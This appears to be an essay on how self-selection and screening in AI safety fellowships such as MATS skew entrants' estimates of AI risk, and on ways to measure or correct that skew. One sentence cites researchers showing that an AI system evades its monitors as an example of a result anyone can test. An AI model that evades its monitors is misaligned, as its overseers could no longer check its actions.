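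Goldman analyses agreement using likelihood ratios, as in the earlier examples. Suppose an expert would believe a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 40% if it is false, so that her belief favours the claim by 2 to 1. A colleague who copies her opinion adds no evidence, even if he copies it only 70% of the time, provided he is as likely to do so when she is wrong as when she is right. But suppose he checks her reasons, and would agree with her 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. His agreement then multiplies the odds by a further 1.5, so the two opinions together favour the claim by 3 to 1.

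Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* reports Jennifer Lackey's reply that experts rarely just copy each other, since they check at least some of each other's work, so a second expert's agreement is nearly always worth something. I think that's right, but people in a self-selected field can lack independence without copying each other. Two fellows who have never met may each have thought hard about AI risk and concluded that it is high. If doubters rarely get in, an outsider who picks two fellows is likely to find that they agree whether or not the risk is high. The same problem arose with the people in the fifth round of arguments, whose acceptance was worth only 1.14 to 1 as evidence.

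Goldman thinks the best evidence is an expert's track record. A novice can't check a prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place that day will be able to see whether it was correct. Experts who keep getting such predictions right must know something others don't, and if they train others, the novice has some reason to trust the trainees too.

People who work on AI risk make some claims that outsiders can later check, such as what the next generation of systems will be able to do. Someone with a good record on these claims deserves more trust, whether they are a safety researcher or a sceptic. But a good record doesn't establish that they can judge the chance that everyone dies.

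### When it takes an expert to recognise one

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen studies fields where novices can't check anyone's record. He calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test whose results outsiders can judge for themselves and no link to another field with such a test. Particle physics isn't an island, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work. His most likely examples are morality and aesthetics.

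On a cognitive island, people have to rely on their own judgement to decide whose judgement is good. Someone who starts out roughly right will pick good advisers and improve, while someone who starts out badly wrong will pick advisers who share her mistakes and become more confident when they agree with her. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can happen without laziness or dishonesty. A selection panel could fall into one by conscientiously choosing fellows who reason well by its own standards, then becoming more confident when they agree with it.

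AI risk is probably not a complete island, since outsiders can check some of the field's claims. It seems closer to what Nguyen calls a "cognitive swamp", or near-island. Nguyen suggests that high finance resembled one before the mortgage crash, when outsiders found its workings very hard to check. An outsider can see that researchers made an AI system misbehave, but needs a long chain of disputed reasoning to get from that to a probability of catastrophe.

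He also argues that people on an island can't agree on a public licence, meaning a way of certifying experts that all sides accept. Libertarians and progressives trust different economists, for example. If he is right, a fellowship can't settle doubts about its screening by appointing a panel of recognised experts, because believers and doubters would recognise different people.

One alternative would be to stop filtering and listen to everyone. Nguyen cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which listening to everyone helped people reach true beliefs only if confident people tended to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched.

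But Nguyen thinks experts on an island can still be useful. Someone with partial knowledge can notice that a particular colleague keeps making arguments that she comes to see are better than her own. A programmer who has never studied AI safety could judge some of the field's researchers and critics this way.

### Should an outsider ignore biased experts?

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, takes a harsher view than Goldman or Nguyen. He argues that an expert's judgement is evidence only if experts are free of the biases that affect novices, and that experts are not free of them. To test the claim about experts' biases, he searched for studies comparing experts with novices and kept 17 of the 21 he found. None showed that expertise makes people immune to bias. The biases ranged from favouring a preferred hypothesis to being swayed by how a question is framed.

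The evidence supports Mizrahi's claim that experts are biased, but that doesn't make their judgement worthless. In one of the studies he cites, clinicians showed less confirmation bias than students. A biased source can also be informative, as a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is. Mizrahi asks whether anyone would trust a thermometer that is right only 55% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, a judge who is right that often provides evidence of 1.22 to 1 for their answer, and ten such judges who independently agreed would provide evidence of more than 7 to 1. The main problem with a self-selected field is that its members aren't an independent sample.

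Mizrahi's argument also gives an outsider no reason to prefer her own judgement, since by his account she has the same biases and knows less.

His distinction between an expert's opinion and the result of a procedure is more helpful. Scientists use blinding because they know they are biased, and other people can repeat an experiment whatever the first team believed. If a researcher with a risk estimate of 90% shows that an AI system evades its monitors, a sceptic can run the same test. An outsider should therefore discount the field's measurements much less than its estimates, but still remember that the researchers chose which tests to run.

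### How large should the discount be?

The odds of belief among entrants equal the odds among applicants multiplied by the ratio of pass rates, as in the first fellowship example. An outsider can therefore divide the entrants' odds by that ratio to get the applicants' odds. If 80% of entrants think the risk is high, their odds are 4 to 1. If believers were three times as likely as equally able doubters to get in, the odds among applicants were 4 to 3, meaning 57% of them thought the risk was high.

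The table does this for several ratios. The last column is for an outsider whose estimate is 10% and who learns that one randomly chosen entrant accepts the case. It assumes that 60% of able people would accept the case if catastrophe is coming and 40% if it isn't.

| Believers' pass rate ÷ doubters' | Share who agree before the screen, if 80% of entrants do | If 95% of entrants do | Outsider's estimate after one entrant agrees |
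|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no skew) | 80% | 95% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 90% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 57% | 86% | 12.0% |
| 6 | 40% | 76% | 11.1% |
| 15 | 21% | 56% | 10.5% |

With a ratio of 3, the outsider should raise her estimate by two points instead of four, so she should discount the entrant's agreement by roughly half. The ratio in the last row is how many times likelier theists were than atheists to specialise in philosophy of religion, and it is probably an extreme. Even at that ratio, the entrant's agreement should raise her estimate a little.

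Nobody has measured the ratio for an AI safety programme. If an outsider thinks it lies between 2 and 6, then 80% agreement inside the field is compatible with anything from 40% to 67% agreement among equally able people outside it, so she can't tell which side has the majority there. She could learn more from near-unanimity, since 95% agreement inside the field would still imply a clear majority outside it at a ratio of 6. The correction accounts only for who got in, so if entrants changed their minds after joining, she would also need to know whether they did so because of evidence or because of the people around them.

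Discounting safety researchers' opinions to zero would also be a mistake. As with the rounds of argument, a discount can only return an outsider to her earlier estimate, not push her below it. Ignoring every safety researcher would mean losing their arguments and experiments as well as their opinions. Worsnip describes Michael Huemer's advice that ordinary people should suspend judgement when experts disagree widely. For AI risk, that would mean keeping a wide range of estimates open rather than settling on a confident figure near zero.

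An outsider can also begin with a group that didn't form around the question. For its surveys, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could contact from a set of leading venues, obscured the topic in the invitation and paid people to respond. These researchers are self-selected in other ways, but not for their interest in AI risk. Their median estimate in December 2024 was 10%. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes an older survey of people who had dedicated their careers to AI safety and governance, whose median for an AI-related catastrophe was also about 10%. The questions and dates differ too much for a close comparison, but an outsider would start at about 10% with either group's median.

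## Which screening criteria would skew entrants' estimates least?

Outsiders can only roughly adjust for self-selection in a field's views, but the organisations that screen entrants could reduce the skew itself by changing who applies, what they ask and how they mark the answers. Most changes address only one of these, and some have serious drawbacks.

### Work tests on unrelated subjects

A programme can set every applicant the same task and mark only the result. If the task has nothing to do with AI, such as finding the flaw in a study of school meals, someone who has read about loss of control for months has no advantage. Reviewers also can't mark applicants down for conclusions about AI that they never had to state. But the test doesn't correct any skew that comes from who chooses to apply.

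Work tests can reject a larger share of applicants than interviews do. *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's Full-Stack Engineer* describes a hiring round at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, in which 45 of 48 candidates passed the screening interview and 8 of the 35 who took the trial task passed it. Ten people passed the interview but never took the task, some because they had withdrawn. If people who care less about an organisation's cause are more likely to drop out when a task takes hours, even a neutral task will lose doubters. Paying candidates for their time should help.

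It is harder to know whether a test on an unrelated subject finds people who will be good at the job. In an unsigned working analysis of its own fellowship, MATS (2026) found that coding test scores predicted who got in but, across three cohorts, had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This is weaker evidence against the test than it seems, because mentors rate only the people who got in. A commenter on the post *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive* argues that scores on the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school, usually don't predict success among admitted students but could still help a university choose among everyone who applies.

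MATS also tested applicants by having them assess a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, the results had almost no correlation (0.03) with MATS's main score for applicants' skills, so the test measured something that score missed. At least one group of mentors shortlisted 47% of the applicants in the top tier and 12% in the bottom tier. But MATS flagged 24 of the 393 people who took the test for misusing AI tools, and those 24 scored as high on average as the top tier. A programme that sets such a test today probably has to supervise it.

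Even a score for general skill can reward past engagement with AI risk. Research skills made up half of the main MATS score, and MATS multiplied that half by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the research she applied to do, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Two applicants with identical marks for every skill could end up 20% apart. Relevant experience may well predict good work, but most people who have already done research on AI risk took it seriously to begin with, so the multiplier probably favours applicants who take it seriously.

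If a job requires reasoning about AI risk, the programme could give every applicant the same ten pages, with the best case for each side, and two hours to write about them. Well-read applicants would still have an advantage, but a smaller one than on a form that asks what they have read.

### Stating both sides

Applicants given both cases could also show that they understand each one. One way is the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011. EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test* defines it as a test of whether someone can state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold them.

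Each applicant would write a case for a high estimate of AI risk and a case for a low one, each in the voice of someone who believes it. People with high estimates would rate the first case, mixed in with statements by others who hold that view, and people with low estimates would do the same with the second. Agreeing with the organisers would give an applicant no advantage, because everyone has to write one statement she believes and one she doesn't.

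*The Ideological Turing Test* reports an experiment of this kind in Britain. Six hundred people each wrote three reasons for their own side and three for the other side on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit. Another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed with the reasons, without knowing which side the writers were on. A reason written for the other side passed if people who held that view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. About 71% of these reasons passed on veganism, 65% on Brexit and 54% on vaccines, and neither side did clearly better on any topic.

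People who often read about the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass. That is encouraging if the screen shouldn't reward past engagement. But almost everyone in Britain had already heard people argue about Brexit. Reading may make more difference on AI risk, where many applicants will have heard only one side or neither.

The pass mark matters a great deal. The researchers also tried a fixed standard, under which an imitation passed only if the rater agreed or strongly agreed with it. 71% of the non-vegans' imitations passed, but only 32% of the vegans' did. The vegans understood their opponents no less well, but non-vegans were lukewarm about all the arguments. They rated those from their own side 4.49 out of 7 on average, while vegans rated theirs 6.00. Doubters about AI risk may be lukewarm in the same way, and a fixed pass mark would then count against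 believers. Comparing imitations with genuine statements avoids this problem.

The test may also be so easy that it screens no one out. For Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they supported a party, and about half of them were pretending. The 746 readers earned a bonus for correct guesses but did no better than chance at telling real supporters from fake ones. Committed partisans pretended as well as moderates did. One reader objected that writing a paragraph isn't a Turing test, because nobody can ask the writer questions. An interview would be harder to fake, but it would also let the interviewer's own views affect the result again.

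Other attempts had the opposite result. Econlib describes a 1972 experiment in which students for and against the Vietnam War wrote statements for both sides. Each side rejected more of the impostors' statements than of its own members'. None of these studies covered AI risk, so nobody knows which pattern it would follow.

A bigger problem is that a screen has to judge individuals. In the British experiment, Leave supporters rated genuine Leave reasons at 5.23 on average and Remainers' imitations at 4.97. Single ratings of those imitations had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so an average of ten ratings would have a standard error of roughly half a point, twice the gap between the two averages. Reducing that error to the size of the gap would take about 45 ratings for each statement, or 9,000 for 200 applicants. A programme could more sensibly use the test as a minimum standard, rejecting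 only people whose account of the other side is a caricature.

Passing also only shows that an applicant knows what opponents typically say. The British researchers deliberately asked writers for reasons an opponent might give, rather than good reasons, so a writer could pass with a popular but weak argument. Applicants today could also have a chatbot write both statements, which was hardly possible when the American researchers collected their data in 2019.

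Taking an ideological Turing test might change people's views. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, turned the test into a game meant to reduce hostility between opponents, and assigned 203 people to defend either their own side or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing. A programme that wants applicants' prior estimates should therefore ask for them before the test.

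### Hiding the conclusion and matching the questions

A simpler way to limit reviewers' bias is to hide applicants' conclusions. Applicants could analyse an argument in one box and give their own risk estimate in another that reviewers never see. In theory, the marks would then depend on the applicants' reasoning.

Reviewers who can't see applicants' conclusions will often guess them. In the earlier example with a pass mark of 7.5, reviewers who took half a point off applicants who disagreed with them passed 16% of those who agreed and 9% of those who didn't. If reviewers don't know applicants' views but guess correctly 70% of the time, the figures become 14% and 11%, so hiding the conclusion removes over half of the gap. A programme could find out how much its reviewers can tell by asking them to guess each applicant's estimate after marking.

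Hiding the conclusion prevents reviewers from spotting an applicant whose reasoning supports an estimate of 5% but who concludes 90%. Preparing the text also takes work. The British researchers rewrote reasons in the first person and removed sarcastic remarks so that raters couldn't identify the writer's side.

MATS used language models to grade applications against a set of criteria. Models make it much easier to test for bias with two versions of the same application, because one model can grade each version in a separate session with no record of the other, while human reviewers would need two separate panels. If the marks differ, the programme has found a bias it can measure and try to correct.

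Matched wording, which pairs each question with a mirror image that favours the other side, takes almost no effort. It corrects bias in the questions but doesn't change the reviewers or the applicant pool. It also can't help with a question that has an answer key. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a question in which applicants ranked AI risks and were scored on how closely their ranking matched a reference ordering. Mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth.

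Scoring applicants on how they rank risks directly rewards a conclusion, although that conclusion isn't a risk estimate. Someone who thinks every danger on the list has a one in a thousand chance could still rank them as MATS does. The score also may not have caused the difference in shortlisting, since applicants who rank the risks "correctly" may be stronger in other ways. A fairer version would ask applicants for the best reason to put their top risk first and the best reason to put it last.

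### Why the pool matters more than the form

None of these methods affects who applies. Of the 1,000 people in the earlier example, 260 engaged with the arguments: 60 with an estimate of 1%, 120 with 10% and 80 with 40%. If they all apply, even a neutral screen will leave their mean estimate at 17.2%, compared with 7.6% for the original thousand.

Similarly, McCurdy and Woodside found no correlation between the scores a Yale student group gave applicants to its effective altruism fellowship and how engaged those people later became. ThomasW explained in the discussion of their post that applicants had already made the effort to fill in the form, do some background reading and turn up for an interview, so the scores did little to narrow the field further.

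Paying people to read the arguments changes who reads them. Suppose 600 people estimate the risk at 1%, 300 at 10% and 100 at 40%. If a payment raises the share who read the arguments from 10% to 50% in the first group and from 40% to 60% in the second, and leaves it at 80% in the third, the mean estimate among readers falls from 17.2% to 9.5%. Of the 300 additional readers, 240 are from the group with the lowest estimates.

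The table compares this with a fairer form, assuming that everyone who engages applies and that the skewed screen passes 10% of the applicants with the lowest estimates, 20% of the middle group and 30% of those with the highest.

| Who applies | Entrants' mean, neutral screen | Entrants' mean, skewed screen |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid readers | 17.2% | 22.3% |
| Paid readers | 9.5% | 15.0% |
| All 1,000 people | 7.6% | 12.4% |

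With these numbers, a skewed screen on the paid pool gives a lower mean estimate than a neutral screen on the unpaid pool. The result depends on the assumed rates, but it suggests that organisers who worry only about their form may be neglecting a larger source of skew, the pool itself.

Payment is expensive, partly because it also goes to people who would have read for nothing. At $200 each, paying all 560 readers costs $112,000, or about $370 for each of the 300 additional ones. Some readers will skim the material to collect the money. And if the payment covers only the reading, part of its effect is lost at the next step. If the readers then apply for an unpaid course at the original rates of 10%, 40% and 80%, the applicants' mean prior estimate will be 19.9%, compared with 25.8% if nobody had been paid to read. An organisation that wants doubters among its entrants therefore has to make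 every stage worth their time.

Payment also doesn't reach people who never hear of the course. To reach them, a programme could draw names at random from a list made for another purpose, such as a conference's authors or an engineering school's graduates. Suppose it invites 200 of the thousand this way, and 40% of the low group, 50% of the middle group and 70% of the high group accept. The 92 who accept have a mean estimate of 9.9%.

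That is slightly worse than the paid pool, but random invitations have two further advantages. The organisers know who declined, so they can offer those people a small sum to answer one question about their estimate and see how much skew remains. A year later, they can also compare everyone they invited with the people on the list they didn't invite, because the two groups were split at random. But many of those who accept won't want a career in AI safety, so random invitations suit an introductory course better than a fellowship.

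### Reserving places by estimate

A more direct approach is to ask applicants for their risk estimates and fill a set share of places from each of the low, middle and high groups. This corrects skew from any source, including a skew in who applied, as long as each group has enough applicants.

Giving each group a third of the places would produce a mean estimate of 17.0%, almost exactly that of the unpaid applicants. To match the thousand people instead, a programme with 50 places would have to give 30 to the low group, 15 to the middle group and 5 to the high group. It would then admit half of the unpaid applicants in the low group and one in 16 of those in the high group.

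With such different pass rates, entrants with high estimates will be on average about 1.2 standard deviations more able than those with low ones, if ability follows the same bell curve in every group and the programme takes the best of each. People on the programme would notice that the doubters seemed weaker, and might conclude that doubt is linked to weak reasoning.

The approach also gives applicants a reason to lie. Suppose 40 of the 80 people with an estimate of 40% realise that doubters have better odds and report 1% instead. The low-estimate group now has 100 people, and if the programme picks 30 of them at random, about 12 will be believers. The mean reported estimate will be 7.6%, as planned, but the entrants' true mean will be 17.0%. If applicants thought the programme preferred believers, doubters would have reason to inflate their estimates. Organisers can't check either kind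 of answer, because they can't observe what applicants really think the risk is.

Reserving a few places for doubters avoids most of these problems, and a field gets most of the benefit of doubters from the first few. A programme could keep these places for people who had publicly argued against high estimates before applications opened, since a public record is much harder to fake than a number on a form. This would do little to change the average estimate, but it would help the field find its errors.

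### How could a programme test its own screen?

To measure how much its screening skews entrants' risk estimates, a programme needs to record each applicant's estimate before selection. Someone outside the selection panel should hold the estimates, and the programme should promise not to use them in any decision. It therefore can't also reserve places for applicants with particular estimates, because applicants who know their answers count have a reason to misreport them.

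Some applicants won't believe the promise, but survey researchers have a method for such cases. Each applicant privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers "above 10%" whatever she thinks, and if it lands tails, she answers truthfully. Nobody can tell whether any one "above 10%" answer is truthful, but about half of all answers are forced, so the true share is about twice the amount by which the reported share exceeds 50%. If 75% of the admitted applicants and 60% of the rejected ones answer "above 10%", the true shares are about 50% and 20%. The programme needs three to six times as many applicants to get the same precision as a direct question.

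The next step is to compare pass rates among equally able applicants. Designers of school and admissions tests routinely do this to check for differential item functioning, where people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting a question right. They sort people into bands by ability and compare the groups within each band.

| Ability band | High estimate: applicants | Passed | Low estimate: applicants | Passed |
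|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 40 | 24 (60%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Lower | 80 | 16 (20%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| All | 120 | 40 (33%) | 120 | 36 (30%) |

Within each band, the odds of passing are 2.25 times as high for applicants with high estimates. The overall pass rates are still nearly equal because the doubters in this example are abler on average, so an organiser who looked only at the bottom row would think the screen was neutral. Test designers commonly treat a question as seriously suspect when this ratio is above about 1.9. They check each question separately, and doing the same would show a programme which part of its form to rewrite.

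All of this depends on a fair measure of ability, which programmes may not have. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses mentors' ratings as the benchmark for good fellows, but those ratings average four things, including "mission alignment". A screen that favoured believers could look accurate by that benchmark if mentors favoured them too. Application features explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. In MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the main skills score had almost no correlation (0.05) with results on an outside work test designed by Anthropic, though only 87 people, all already highly selected, had taken both.

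Judging a screen by the wrong benchmark can even make openness look like a fault. *LSE EA's Fellowship Application Scores Moderately Predicted*, a post about a student group at the London School of Economics, reports that applicants with higher marks for open-mindedness later engaged less with the group. One possible reason is that open-minded people prefer to read widely rather than commit to one community. A commenter suspected that the marks measured something other than open-mindedness. Either way, a group that judged its screen by later engagement would conclude that it should stop looking for open-minded people.

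MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* comes closest to testing whether risk views matter among equally able applicants. It covers 791 applicants who reached the last stage of MATS's main research track, 147 of whom mentors shortlisted. In random pairs of one shortlisted and one rejected applicant, the shortlisted one had the higher main skills score about 68% of the time. Adding the score for ranking AI risks "correctly" raised this by 2.8 percentage points, with a plausible range from −0.6 to 6.2. So applicants with equal skills scores may have had better chances if they agreed with MATS about which risks matter most, but the evidence is inconclusive. Earlier stages had already removed many of those who disagreed.

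Small programmes will struggle to detect a skew. To have a good chance of telling a pass rate of 20% from one of 10%, a programme needs about 200 applicants in each group, so most would have to pool several years. Those years won't be strictly comparable. *Capacity constraints make admissions processes less predictable* points out that when places are limited, whether one person gets in depends on who else applies. A screen that looked neutral one year could look skewed the next because the news had attracted different applicants.

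The same records can separate the effect of selection from the effect of the course. Applicants who scored just above the cut-off are probably very similar to those who scored just below it, except that the first group took the course. Suppose the two groups' average estimates are 14% and 13% before the course, and 22% and 16% a year later. The rejected applicants' average rose by three points without the course, perhaps because of the news, so the course accounts for about five of the entrants' eight points. A large gap before the course could mean that reviewers had nudged people they agreed with over the cut-off. MATS could use the 63 or so people on its waiting list as the comparison group, leaving out any who later got a place. The result applies only to people near the cut-off, and the programme would probably have to pay the rejected applicants to answer.

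### A neutral screen or a mirror of the population?

Even a programme that could measure all this would have to choose between a neutral screen and entrants who mirror the population. The two aims conflict unless everyone applies and ability is unrelated to risk estimates. In the example with reserved places, matching the thousand people meant admitting doubters at eight times the rate of believers.

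The better aim depends on why the entrants are being selected. A fellowship that trains researchers has good reason to prefer a neutral screen, because it mainly needs to find people who will do good work, and few applicants would accept losing a place over an honest opinion. A panel whose average estimate will appear in a newspaper should mirror the population it claims to represent. Problems arise when people treat a fellowship's entrants as such a panel.

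In that case it is often easier to adjust the average than to change who takes part. Pollsters adjust averages by reweighting, which means counting each answer in proportion to the number of people it represents. In the example without payment, the 60 engagers with a prior estimate of 1% represent 600 people, so each gets a weight of 10. Those at 10% get a weight of 2.5 and those at 40% a weight of 1.25. After reading, the engagers' plain average was 41.3%. Their weighted average was 21.3%, the same as the whole thousand would have averaged if they had all read the material and responded in the same way.

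That last condition may well fail, because the firmest doubters are the most likely to have stayed away. If those who stayed away would have only doubled their odds, the weighted figure is still five points too high, but it is much closer than 41.3%.

Reweighting also needs information that surveys in this field rarely collect. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, the researcher wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and got 44 replies. He warned that people's views might have affected whether they responded, but he couldn't correct for that without knowing the views of those who didn't. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* makes a similar complaint about citing surveys of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who work on long-term AI, comparing it to citing the beliefs of specialists in philosophy of religion. Correcting such a survey would require knowing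 what respondents thought before they entered the field and how common those views were among the people who could have entered it.

Heavy weights also make the result less reliable. The 260 weighted answers are about as informative as 145 unweighted ones. In a cohort of 26 people, with 6 from the low group, each of those 6 would count for a tenth of the weighted average. If one of them went from 5% to 50% after a persuasive weekend, the average would rise by 4.5 points. If the screen had admitted nobody from the low group, there would be no answers from that group to weight.
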